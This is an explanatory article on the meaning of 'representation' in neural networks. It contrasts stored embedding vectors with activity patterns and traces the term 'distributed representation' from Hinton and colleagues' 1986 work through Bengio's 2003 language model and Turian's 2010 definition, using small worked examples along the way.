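# What "representation" means in neural networks: learned vectors and distributed activity patterns

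## What inside a neural network can be called a representation?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers through many small, similar calculations. Training on data, rather than a programmer, sets the details of those calculations. Researchers call something inside a network a representation when it stands for something outside it, such as a word, a face, or a position on a chessboard, but they do not always mean the same kind of thing. Suppose two researchers want a language model's representation of the word "dog". One opens the file of trained numbers and copies the row for "dog" from a table that has a row for every word. The other runs the model on a sentence containing "dog" and records the activity of one of its layers. Both now have a list of numbers, possibly of the same length, and both may call it a distributed representation.

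Both the table of learned vectors and the network's activity on an input can be called representations. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) studies the table because its contents affect everything the model computes, whatever the input text. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses the term "internal representation" for the outputs of all the inner units on one particular input. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) treats the table and the activity as two representation spaces of a single model, each with 768 numbers per vector. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and they doubt that any one concept would satisfy everybody, including their own co-authors.

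### Units, weights and layers

A neural network is built from units, also called neurons. Each unit receives several numbers and produces one. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. *Neural Networks*, a chapter of Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook on language processing, gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87. The activation function is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and it turns 0.87 into 0.70. This result is the unit's activity on those inputs. Other inputs would give a different activity with the same weights and bias.

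A simpler and very common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Networks need a nonlinear function like this because, if units only multiplied and added, a single layer could compute anything that a stack of layers could.

A layer is a group of units side by side, and a hidden layer is one that lies between the network's input and its output. The outputs of a layer form a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. You can picture the vector as an arrow in a space with one axis per number, so a layer of three units has a three-dimensional space. A basis is a set of axes for writing down coordinates. The obvious basis for a layer has one axis per unit. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, writes a unit's axis as the vector with a 1 in that unit's place and 0 everywhere else. Other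 axes would also work, and rotating the axes changes an arrow's coordinates without changing the arrow.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed afterwards. According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), current language models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters. Unlike parameters, activities are computed when the network runs on an input, and the next run overwrites them.

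### A network small enough to work by hand

An example network has a vocabulary of three words, "dog", "hot" and "guard", and takes two of them at a time as input, a context word and then a current word. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not learned through training.

Words must be converted to numbers before a network can process them. The simplest way is a one-hot code, which has one input unit per word and sets the present word's unit to 1 and all others to 0. With a three-word vocabulary, "dog" becomes [1, 0, 0], "hot" becomes [0, 1, 0] and "guard" becomes [0, 0, 1]. Each word lies along its own axis, which is why *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) writes a one-hot word as a basis vector. Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so the code can't represent similarities between words.

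Next comes a table that gives each word two numbers.

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 |
| hot | −1 | 2 |
| guard | 1 | −1 |

Multiplying a word's one-hot vector by this table picks out one row, which is the word's embedding vector. For "dog" the sum is 1 × [2, 1] + 0 × [−1, 2] + 0 × [1, −1], which is [2, 1]. Software usually skips the multiplication and fetches the row by its number, which is why the table is called a lookup table.

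The last part is a hidden layer of three units. It takes four numbers as input, the context word's row followed by the current word's row, and uses the ReLU activation function.

| Hidden unit | Weights on the context row | Weights on the current row | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer computes h = ReLU(We + b), where e is the four-number input, W the grid of weights, b the biases and h the layer's activity. The simple language model in *Neural Networks* has the same form, but it takes three context words as input and adds a layer that gives a probability to every possible next word.

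When the network runs on "hot dog", the input is [−1, 2, 2, 1]. Unit 1 gets −1 + 2 + 1 = 2. Unit 2 gets 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Unit 3 gets −1 − 2 + 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The activity pattern is [2, 2, 0]. For "guard dog", the input is [1, −1, 2, 1]. The three totals are 4, −1 and 3, so the pattern is [4, 0, 3].

The row for "dog" was [2, 1] both times, so the researcher who reads the table would find [2, 1] even if nobody ever ran the network. The researcher who records activity finds [2, 2, 0] or [4, 0, 3], depending on the phrase. These patterns are not stored in the file. The network computes them from the stored vectors, using the same twelve weights and three biases for all nine possible two-word inputs.

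The two patterns are not enough to show that unit 2 stands for food and unit 3 for animals. The input "guard hot" has no animal in it, yet it gives [2, 0, 4], and 4 is the highest activity unit 3 reaches on any of the nine inputs.

The stored vector and the activity coincide at the embedding layer. When "dog" arrives, the network fetches its row, and the numbers 2 and 1 become activity that feeds into the hidden layer. In *Lecture 7*, Grosse calls the numbers retrieved from the lookup table the "activation vector for the embedding layer". He also notes that the lookup is equivalent to an ordinary layer without an activation function, so the same two numbers are the weights on the connections leaving the input unit for "dog". Because a parameter, a connection weight and an activity can all have the same value here, using "representation" loosely is often harmless at this layer. In the next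 layer, the activity also depends on the context word, so it no longer matches the stored vector.

### The same two vectors in a large language model

Current language models are transformers, networks whose layers pass information between positions in a text. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Neural Networks* gives typical vocabularies as 60,000 to 300,000 tokens, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions 4,096 numbers per token as a common size. At that size, a table with one row for each of 100,000 tokens holds about 410 million parameters.

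*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after the lookup, a row becomes the starting value of a running sum called the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own sum. In every layer, an attention block adds information from other positions, and a feed-forward block adds the result of passing the current sum through a layer of ordinary units. The value of the sum at a given depth is the hidden state there. Because layers only add to the sum, a hidden state has as many numbers as the row it began from, which makes the two easy to compare but also easy to confuse. In the three-word network, by contrast, the row had two numbers and the pattern had three.

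*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses the stock example of the word "bank" in a sentence about a river and a sentence about depositing money. The model starts with the same embedding for "bank" in both sentences and ends with two quite different vectors.

Older models add a position vector to the token's row from the embedding table before the first layer. Zhang and colleagues explain that most recent models introduce position later, inside the attention block, so the hidden state before the first layer is just the table row. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares hidden states layer by layer but leaves out this starting layer because it contains no information from the context.

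If "dog" has a different hidden state in every sentence, anyone who wants a single hidden state for "dog" must first choose which sentences to use, a choice that reading a vector from the table doesn't require. The same paper tries four ways of supplying a context, one of which averages over many sentences. When a word consists of several tokens, the paper averages over the tokens as well. Averaging is sensible, but the result can be a vector that no run of the network produces. For example, the mean of [2, 2, 0] and [4, 0, 3] is [3, 1, 1.5], but the three-word network uses only whole numbers, so it can never output 1.5.

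*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) finds representations at three scales: the activity of one neuron, the activity of a layer, and the whole space of activities a network can have. Even for a fixed sentence, "the activity of a layer" can refer to more than one vector. The hidden state in the residual stream is a running sum, while the outputs of the units inside the feed-forward block form a separate vector with its own length. Zhang and colleagues list the two as different objects of study. Others can therefore check an activity pattern only if they know which text, position, layer, and vector within that layer it comes from.

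The word "embedding" is also ambiguous. *Neural Networks* calls the table row a static embedding and the context-dependent vector a contextual embedding, while *From Tokens To Agents* calls the latter "dynamic embeddings". It is safer to use "embedding vector" for the stored row and "hidden state" for the vector computed during a run.

Two arguments favour calling the activity pattern, rather than the stored row, the representation. First, Bau notes that each layer of a feedforward network, in which signals only move forward, fully determines everything after it, so what the later layers do with "dog" depends on the pattern they receive. Second, activity meets the loosest standard that Baker and colleagues describe, under which an internal state represents a thing if the state depends statistically on that thing. The stored row by itself does badly by this standard, because it is the same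 in every run and only the choice of row depends on the input.

The argument for calling a word's row a representation is that the row stays the same whatever sentence the word appears in. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares the row to a word's invariant meaning, as opposed to its meaning on a particular occasion, and examines how far the first determines the second. In the three-word network, the row doesn't fully determine the hidden state, since [2, 1] leads to two different patterns. Every run with that word starts from the same row, while the hidden state is what the network has computed at some point in one run. Because the two are different things, confusion arises only when someone uses evidence about one in an argument about the other.

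### Continuous numbers and shared units

A local representation has one unit for each item in a stated set. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a distributed representation as one in which each item activates many units and each unit helps represent many items.

The definition of a distributed representation does not mention continuous numbers. People who know the term from word embeddings, where every entry is some decimal fraction, often take the decimals to be the point. Four codes for the same three words, over three units, pull the two properties apart. (With so few units, "many" can only mean two or three.)

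| Code | dog | hot | guard | Continuous values? | Units shared between words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | no | no |
| Dense binary | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | no | yes |
| Graded single-unit | 0.7, 0, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0, 0.9 | yes | no |
| Dense real-valued | 0.8, −0.3, 0.5 | −0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.1, −0.7 | yes | yes |

The graded code might belong to a speech recogniser in which each word has its own unit, whose activity reflects how clear the word was. A clear "dog" gives 0.7 and a mumbled one gives 0.3. Although these values are continuous, the code is still local because a single unit represents each word.

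The dense binary code is the reverse case. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter, describes four on-off neurons that together code sixteen coloured shapes, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. Grosse gives a more readable example, a table of words marked 1 or 0 for properties such as academic, plural and person. "Students" and "colleges" both have 1s for academic and plural but differ on person and building. Each word uses several columns and most columns are used for several words, even though every entry is 1 or 0.

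Some practical consequences depend on whether words share units, not on whether the units take decimal values. If we delete the first unit from each code, the one-hot and graded codes lose "dog" completely and keep the other two words intact. In the dense binary code, "dog" and "hot" both change, to [1, 0] and [0, 1], but all three words can still be told apart, as they can in the dense real-valued code.

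Whether a code is local depends on the stated set of items as well. Olah also describes a code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape. This code is local for colours but not for coloured shapes, since a red square needs two neurons and the neuron for red is used for every other red shape too.

An embedding can therefore be a learned vector of real numbers without being distributed in the 1986 sense. Training could in principle produce a table with the rows [3, 0, 0], [0, 2, 0] and [0, 0, 5]. Each row would be a valid embedding vector, but the code would be local, with one column per word. In the table worked through above, every word uses both columns. Seeing this requires the other rows as well as [2, 1], just as seeing whether the units of a hidden layer are shared requires many inputs.

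## What did "distributed representation" mean in 1986?

In 1986, "distributed representation" described patterns of activity. In the chapter by Hinton and colleagues, a code was distributed only if each entity was represented by many units and each unit helped represent many entities. If "dog" had a hundred units to itself and "hot" had another hundred, the words would share no units, so the code would be a local one with spare copies. If the same single unit represented every animal, it would serve many entities, but no animal would have its own pattern.

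The definition doesn't require training to have produced the patterns or the network to keep them anywhere. A conventional computer stores each item at an address. In the memory the chapter describes, units excite and inhibit one another until their activity settles into a stable pattern, and storing an item means adjusting the connections so that its pattern becomes stable. A partial description, such as an intelligent actor who is also a politician, activates some of the units, and their interactions complete the pattern. Hinton and colleagues write that "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". Each connection helps to store many patterns, so no part of the weights belongs to a single item. On this account, the representation of "dog" is a pattern of activity and can't be found in a file of weights.

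In the chapter's terms, each active unit stands for a "microfeature" of the item, and each connection stands for a "microinference", a plausible guess from one microfeature to another. A stable pattern violates fewer of these guesses than nearby patterns do. There is therefore no sharp line between remembering and reconstructing. A pattern may be stable because the network encountered it before, or because of how storing several other patterns changed the connections, and the two cases may seem the same to whoever is remembering.

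Psychologists already had theories of the mind based on semantic networks, which draw concepts as nodes with labelled links between them, and production systems, which are sets of if-then rules. Hinton and colleagues present distributed representations as "one way of implementing these more abstract schemes in parallel networks", and say it is wrong to treat them as an alternative to those schemes. But they say this implementation also adds abilities, such as recall from partial descriptions and automatic generalisation, and that the abstract schemes may capture only the coarse features of what the network computes.

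### Chimpanzees and onions

Hinton and colleagues use an example to show how overlapping patterns can produce generalisation automatically. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a network, storing the new fact changes the weights on connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of the same units are active for gorillas, so the change also affects the network's output for gorillas.

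Suppose a network represents each ape species with three active units, two shared by all apes and one unique to that species. An output unit for "likes onions" adds up the weights from the active units, and all the weights start at 0. To train the network that chimpanzees like onions, we add 0.3 to each of their three weights, which gives an output of 0.9. The output for gorillas also rises, to 0.6, because they share two of those units, even though the network has had no training on gorillas.

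Now suppose that gibbons and orangutans turn out to dislike onions, so their outputs should be 0. If we make small corrections until all three facts fit, the weights from the shared units fall to about 0.13 each, the weight from the chimpanzee's own unit rises to about 0.64, and the output for gorillas drops to about 0.26. This matches the chapter's prediction that the estimate for gorillas will fall, though perhaps not to its starting value, and that liking onions will become mostly specific to chimpanzees. With one unit per species, the output for gorillas would have stayed at 0 throughout.

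How the network generalises depends entirely on which patterns overlap. If the apes had been given random patterns, the network would have generalised from chimpanzees to whatever happened to share their units. When the items to remember are unrelated, this effect is unwanted and is called interference.

A local network can imitate the result if activity spreads from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals. Hinton and colleagues admit that it is hard to clearly distinguish such a network from a distributed one, because many units become active in both. The main difference they see is that the local network has one unit as a "handle" for the concept, which makes it easy to attach something arbitrary like a name.

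To add a concept, a local network needs a spare unit that already has the right connections. In a network of a million units, each with ten thousand random connections, the chance that even one unit is connected to all six units in a given set is one in a million. A distributed network needs only a new stable pattern over its existing units. Small changes to many weights can gradually split one old pattern into two.

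### Coarse coding

The chapter includes a short derivation showing that, contrary to what you might expect, responding to many things does not make a unit worse at identifying any of them precisely.

Suppose a network represents the position of a dot on a square using units that are each either on or off. A local code divides the square into small zones that don't overlap and gives each zone a unit. With 100 units, the zones form a 10-by-10 grid, so the code can distinguish 10 positions in each direction. If an item varies in k ways, the zones have to fill a k-dimensional space, and the number of positions the code can distinguish along each dimension grows only as the kth root of n, the number of units.

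Coarse coding uses larger, overlapping zones instead. Each unit is active when the dot is within a distance r of the centre of its zone, and the centres are placed at random. As the dot moves along a line, the set of active units changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so we can measure accuracy by counting the edges it crosses. Every zone that the line passes through contributes two edges, one where the line enters and one where it leaves.

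The line passes through a zone if the centre lies within r of the line. On the square, such centres fill a strip of width 2r, so their number is proportional to n times r. If the square has sides of length 1, with 100 units and a radius of 0.1, the strip covers a fifth of the area. The line passes through about 20 zones and the code changes about 40 times, compared with 10 positions for the local code. Doubling the radius gives about 80 changes. (These figures ignore what happens at the edges of the square.)

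In more dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder around the line. Its length is fixed and its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so its volume grows as r to the power k − 1. Hinton and colleagues therefore get

accuracy ∝ n · r^(k−1)

Their example with six dimensions is the end of an edge in three-dimensional space, which has a position and an orientation. Doubling the radius of each unit's zone multiplies the accuracy by 2 to the fifth power, or 32. Each coarse unit locates an item only roughly, but the item must lie where the zones of all the active units overlap, and that region can be tiny. A local code with a million units would distinguish just 10 values along each of the six dimensions.

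Hinton points out in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that in one dimension the exponent is 0, so the size of the zones makes no difference. The same slides give a two-dimensional example in which three overlapping grids, with cells three times as wide, replace one fine grid. Each coarse grid needs a ninth of the units, so the three together need a third. For a 9-by-9 grid, that is roughly 27 units instead of 81.

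Coarse coding gives this saving only when items are sparse. If several dots fall within one zone, the active units no longer show how many dots there are or where each one is. Coarse coding therefore represents single items more accurately but makes close neighbours harder to tell apart. The chapter's rule of thumb is that a zone should be about as wide as the gap between dots present at the same time.

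Coarse coding also works well only when the right response to an item is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. If each active unit adds its own effect on the rest of the network, neighbouring dots will have similar effects because they share most of their units. This is fine for most spatial tasks at a small enough scale, but bad when two neighbouring items call for quite different responses.

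### The binding problem

A code can locate the dot with fewer units for the same accuracy by assigning some units to horizontal positions and the others to vertical positions. Each dot then switches on one unit of each kind, and accuracy grows in proportion to the number of units. This code minimally meets the definition of a distributed representation, since each dot uses two units and each unit responds to every dot in its row or column.

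The code becomes ambiguous when there are two dots. Dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) turn on the same four units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). The activity doesn't specify which features belong together, which Hinton and colleagues call the binding problem. A network with separate units for colours and shapes has the same problem with a yellow triangle next to a blue circle.

The problem can also appear with a single dot. Suppose an output unit should respond to (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), but not to (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). No choice of weights can achieve this. For each wanted response, the weights from the two active units must add up to more than the output unit's threshold, so all four weights must add up to more than twice the threshold. The two unwanted combinations use the same four weights between them, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold.

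A unit for every combination of x and y would solve the problem, but that is the local code again, which needs many units. Often units for a few combinations are enough. In the chapter's example of a tiny language, strings start with w or l, continue with i or e, and end with g or r, and only "wig" and "leg" are words. Units for single letters can't separate words from non-words, but units for the pairs "wi" and "le", plus one for a final r, can. The pair units are conjunctive units. They are not the same as one unit per word, since "wi" also occurs in the non-word "wir".

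Sentences need binding as well. If the patterns for chimpanzee and onion use the same units, the network can't hold both at once, let alone record which of them likes the other. Hinton and colleagues use a separate group of units for each role, one for the one who likes and one for what is liked. Each group can represent any item as a distributed pattern. To represent a whole with parts, they suggest adding up patterns that each combine an item with its role, an idea that later work on tensor products formalized.

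### Words, meanings and damage

Hinton and colleagues chose the example of linking words' spellings to their meanings because giving each word its own unit seems the obvious approach. Arbitrary pairs like these should be the hardest case for shared units. "Cat" and "cot" look alike but have unrelated meanings, so generalising from one to the other doesn't help.

In their alternative, a middle unit comes on for any word in some set, perhaps all the words that start with a certain letter. It then supports every feature of meaning that any word in its set has. A feature comes on only if all the active middle units support it. The features of the correct word always pass this test. A wrong feature gets through only if, by chance, every active set contains some other word that has it. If p is the proportion of words with the feature, w the number of words in each set and u the number of active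 middle units, the chance of this is

f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

When 1% of words have a feature, each set contains 200 words (w) and each word activates 100 sets (u), the probability f that the wrong feature comes on is about one in two million, and the network needs only half as many middle units as there are words. The scheme fails when features are common. If 20% of words share a feature and w and u stay the same, the wrong feature is almost certain to come on.

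The chapter also reports a simulation with 20 middle units and 20 words, whose meanings were random sets of features. After long training, the network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing a middle unit then caused slightly more errors on several words, where a local code would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those its output was exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare these substitutions to deep dyslexia, a result of some brain injuries, in which a person may read PEACH aloud as APRICOT.

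They then added noise to the connections of all the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retrained the network on most of the words. It relearned quickly. More surprisingly, it also improved on the words left out of the retraining, although the pairings were random, so the other words carried no information about them. All the weights help to store every word, so removing the noise for some words removes part of it for the rest. Hinton and colleagues call this recovery a signature of distributed representations. It's a useful test because it depends on units jointly representing each word, which you couldn't detect from a list of decimals alone.

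### Letting training choose the patterns

All these benefits depend on good patterns, and the chapter lists choosing them among the unsolved problems. Researchers had mostly picked patterns by hand or at random. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used training to find them instead.

Hinton used two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and the same structure. He turned them into facts with three terms, such as (Colin, has-father, James), using twelve relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to produce the person who completes the fact. There are 104 such questions with answers in the trees. A few have two answers; Colin, for example, has two aunts. Paccanaro and Hinton count each answer separately in *Learning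 Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, which gives 112.

Signals pass through the network in this order:

| Stage | Units | What the units receive |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 for person 1, 12 for the relationship | One active unit in each set |
| First hidden layer | 6 for person 1, 6 for the relationship | Each group of 6 sees only its own input set |
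| Central layer | 12 | Both groups of 6 |
| Last hidden layer | 6 | The central layer |
| Output | 24, one for each possible person 2 | The last hidden layer |

The input is a one-hot code, so it doesn't encode that Colin and Charlotte are siblings or that James is English. All the information the network uses about person 1 has to pass through six units.

The activation function is again the sigmoid, also called the logistic function. It turns the total input xⱼ of unit j into the activity yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)).

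Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions, starting from small random weights. After each sweep through the 100, he used back-propagation to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the total error, working backward from the output layer by layer. He then changed each weight slightly in the direction that reduced the error and shrank all the weights by 0.2%. This shrinking, called weight decay, pulls a weight toward zero unless it keeps reducing the error, so the large weights that remain are easier to interpret. Training lasted 1,500 sweeps, but without weight decay, 573 were enough to bring the error close to zero.

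By then the network got all 100 training questions right, with activities above 0.8 for the correct output units and below 0.2 for all the others. Hinton ran the procedure twice from different random weights and tested each network on the four questions left out of training. An answer counted as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. One network got all four right and the other got three.

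Eight test answers are weak evidence, though stronger than the number suggests, because Person 1 in each test question had appeared with other people during training but never with the correct answer. A method that only learned which people appear together would therefore have tended to answer wrongly. But Paccanaro and Hinton write that the 1986 network had trouble when many facts were missing from training. Their own method, which learns a vector for each person and a matrix for each relationship, could generally complete all 112 facts after training without 28 of them.

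A recent re-implementation, cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, did worse than Hinton's two runs. Six of its ten runs learned the whole training set, and the average test score was 1.9 out of 4. It used different activation functions, a different error measure and a slightly different tree, so its results are weak evidence of how often Hinton's method would succeed.

### What the six units came to encode

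Hinton examined the six units for person 1 by drawing the weights they receive from the 24 input units. Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Unit 6 encodes which branch of the family the person belongs to, though Hinton later wrote in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989) that unit 4 encodes the branch. The network learned these features, which don't appear in the input or output codes, because they make the answers easier to predict.

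Nationality doesn't affect most of the units other than unit 1, so an English person and the Italian in the same place in the other family tree have similar patterns. What the network learns about one family therefore carries over to the other, as the fact about chimpanzees carried over to gorillas, although this time nobody had arranged for the patterns to overlap.

The later layers can then use features instead of names. In the 1989 account, Hinton gives two examples of such micro-inferences: the father of a middle-aged person is old, and the father of an Italian is Italian. Each helps the network infer many facts, including some that were not in the training set. A network with a separate unit for every fact would have no basis for inferring a new one.

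No unit encoded the sex of person 1, probably because each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is a woman whether person 1 is male or female. One of the six relationship units did nothing but predict the sex of person 2. Hinton expected that adding a word like "spouse" would have led the network to encode the sex of person 1, because that would then help narrow down the answer. The learned code can therefore omit an obvious property of a person if the task never requires it.

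At least three of the six units can therefore be described plainly, but the code is still distributed in the chapter's sense, because Unit 1 helps to represent all 24 people and no unit identifies Colin by itself. The 1986 definition does not require single units to be uninterpretable. Hinton wanted to avoid arguing over whether the network really understands what "old" means, so he suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active. Described this way, each unit divides the 24 people into two sets, more or less sharply, and a good unit's division helps to express the regularities of the family.

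As with the coloured shapes earlier, whether a code is local or distributed depends on which items we choose, and Hinton complained in 1989 that forgetting this caused confusion. The six-unit code is distributed for people, but unit 1 looks like a local code for nationality.

The network did not always learn readable units, either. In cybertronai's version, it again learned nationality, generation and branch, but spread each over several units. That version left out weight decay, which Hinton had added to make the weights easier to read. It also changed several other things, so the missing weight decay may not be the reason.

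### Six weights and six activities

Hinton drew conclusions about activity from weights. In most layers that would be risky, because a unit's activity depends on all its inputs and each weight applies to only one of them. It is safe for the six person units because their input is one-hot.

When Colin is person 1, the one-hot input picks out his weights, just as it picked out a word's row in the three-word network. The total input to unit j is the weight from Colin's input unit, plus the unit's bias if it has one. Hinton's equations show no bias, but Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, which describes the same network, allows for one through an extra input that is always 1. So

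yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−(wⱼ,Colin + bⱼ)))

Suppose, with invented numbers and no biases, that the six weights from Colin's input unit are 2, −1, 0, 3, −3 and 0.5. Then the six activities are 0.88, 0.27, 0.50, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.62 whenever Colin is person 1, whatever the relationship. The logistic function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so anyone who knows the activities and the biases can recover the weights.

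The six weights are a learned vector for Colin, and the six activities are a distributed representation in the chapter's sense. Here the two are nearly the same, so calling both "Colin's representation" does no harm. Rumelhart and colleagues do something close to this in two neighbouring captions. In one, they write that the groups learn to encode people as "distributed patterns of activity", and in the next, they show the incoming weights to explain what the units encode.

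The weights and activities are only nearly the same because the logistic function squeezes large values together. Weights of 0 and 2 give activities of 0.50 and 0.88, while weights of 4 and 6 give 0.98 and almost 1.00. Two people whose weights are far apart can therefore have activities that are close together. The embedding layer in the earlier three-word network has no such function, so its weights and activities match exactly.

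In the next layer, the activity no longer matches a person's learned weights. The central units combine the person with the relationship, so Colin produces one pattern with "has-father" and another with "has-aunt", and neither equals any of his weight vectors. Colin has a second learned vector at the output end of the network, made up of the six weights into his output unit. The activity multiplied by those weights depends on the question, because Colin is the answer to both "Who is James's son?" and "Who is Charlotte's brother?" Hinton accepted that a concept would have quite different representations in different roles.

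A footnote in the 1986 paper compares the one-hot input to the words of a language, which stand for concepts but indicate very little about how to represent them. Hinton also saw that words would be harder to represent than the people in the family trees, because many words are ambiguous, while each name in the trees refers to one person. His example, "bank", is still used to illustrate the effect of context.

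In a later set of course slides, the diagrams for encoding people and words look very similar. *Learning to predict the next word*, by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, labels the six units "distributed encoding of person 1". A few slides later, in a network that predicts the next word of a text, the same position holds a "learned distributed encoding" of a word, and the arrow leading to it is labelled "table look-up".

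## How did the term come to mean a learned word vector, and how are such vectors tested?

In Hinton's family-tree network, a person's six learned weights and the six activities they produced were so similar that either could be called the person's representation. Researchers who trained networks on ordinary text kept the term "distributed representation" but came to use it for the weights. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) describes a network that predicts the next word of a text. It cites Hinton for "the (old) idea of learning a distributed representation for symbolic data", but in its model each word's representation is a row in a matrix of learned weights.

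### Words as rows of a matrix

Most language models at the time worked by counting. A trigram model, for example, estimates a word's probability from how often it followed the previous two words in the training text. Counting fails for longer contexts because most long sequences never occur in the training text. Bengio and colleagues calculate that a full table of probabilities for ten-word sequences, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, would need about 10⁵⁰ numbers. Counts also ignore similarity between words. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should raise the probability a model gives to "A dog was running in a room", but in a table of counts "cat" and "dog" are separate entries.

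Their network starts from a matrix C with one row for each word in the vocabulary. If C(w) is the row for word w, and the context consists of the n − 1 preceding words, the network computes

x = (C(wₜ₋₁), C(wₜ₋₂), …, C(wₜ₋ₙ₊₁))

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

The first line joins the rows of the context words end to end. In the second line, H holds the weights into a hidden layer, U holds the weights out of it, and W holds the weights of optional connections that skip it. The vectors d and b are biases. The function tanh is S-shaped like the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. The vector y has one score for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

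The larger of their two experiments used 14 million words of Associated Press news. The vocabulary had 17,964 words, each with a row of 100 numbers in C, so C held about 1.8 million of the network's 11.9 million parameters. The context was five words, so x had 500 numbers, and the hidden layer had 60 units. Training adjusts C together with all the other weights. After each example, the only rows of C that change are those of the words in the context. A word has the same row in all five positions.

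Bengio and colleagues write that the model learns "a distributed representation for each word", meaning that word's row. Soon afterwards they call x, which consists of the same rows, "the word features layer activation vector", and they count this lookup as a hidden layer. The stored numbers and the activity are identical at this layer, as in the three-word network, so using both names is harmless. The 60 units in the next layer also produce a pattern of activity, which depends on all five context words, but the definition covers only the rows.

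The reason for wanting such representations stayed the same under the new definition. If "cat" and "dog" have similar rows, the network makes similar predictions after either word, so training on a sentence about a cat also changes what it predicts about dogs. In the 1986 chapter, overlapping patterns likewise let what a network learned about chimpanzees carry over to gorillas.

The results were good for the time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a perplexity of 100 is about as bad as choosing among 100 equally likely words each time. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of English, the best network reached 252 when averaged with a trigram model, compared with 312 for the best counting model. On the news text the figures were 109 and 117, after the network had trained for three weeks on 40 processors. The counting model that scored 312 sorted words into 500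 classes and used those classes to generalise, so the network beat a method that already used a cruder kind of similarity. But the two models differ in many other ways, and lower perplexity alone doesn't show what the rows contain.

### "Dense, low-dimensional, and real-valued"

Turian, Ratinov and Bengio (2010) define the new usage in *Word representations*. They write that a distributed representation "is dense, low-dimensional, and real-valued", and that distributed word representations "are called word embeddings". Dense means that most entries are not zero, and low-dimensional means that each vector has far fewer entries than there are words in the vocabulary. They describe a word representation as a "mathematical object associated with each word", which excludes a pattern that exists only while a network runs.

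Of the three criteria, density comes closest to the 1986 idea. If nearly all entries in a table are nonzero, each word uses many columns and each column is used by many words, so an ordinary embedding table shares its columns in the way Hinton and colleagues wanted units to be shared. But a distributed representation need not be dense. For example, a layer of 10,000 on-off units in which each item activates 50 can be distributed in the 1986 sense, but its patterns are neither dense nor low-dimensional, and their values are only 0 and 1.

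Turian and colleagues keep one of the older arguments, calling these vectors compact because the number of clusters they can distinguish grows exponentially with the number of columns, as it does with on-off units. But their main interest was practical. They added learned word vectors to existing programs that find names in text or split sentences into phrases, and accuracy improved. Their paper later won a ten-year Test of Time Award from the Association for Computational Linguistics, which suggests that it has been widely read in the field.

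### Distributed and distributional

The same definition includes a warning not to confuse "distributed" with "distributional". A distributional representation is derived from the contexts in which a word occurs. Turian and colleagues explain that it usually starts as a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, such as a neighbouring word or a document. Each cell counts how often the word occurs in that context. Latent semantic analysis (LSA), for example, counts words in documents, then compresses the table to a few hundred columns.

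"Distributional" therefore refers to where the numbers come from, and "distributed" to how they encode the word. A vector can be either without being the other. *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (Ferrone and Zanzotto, 2017) gives an example of a distributed code that counts a word's vowels, consonants and other symbols, so "mouse" becomes [3, 2, 0]. This code is not distributional because it depends only on the word's spelling, not on the sentences in which the word appears.

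| Word vector | Do words share columns? | Few columns, mostly nonzero? | Derived from contexts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | no | no | no |
| Counts of letters by type | yes | yes | no |
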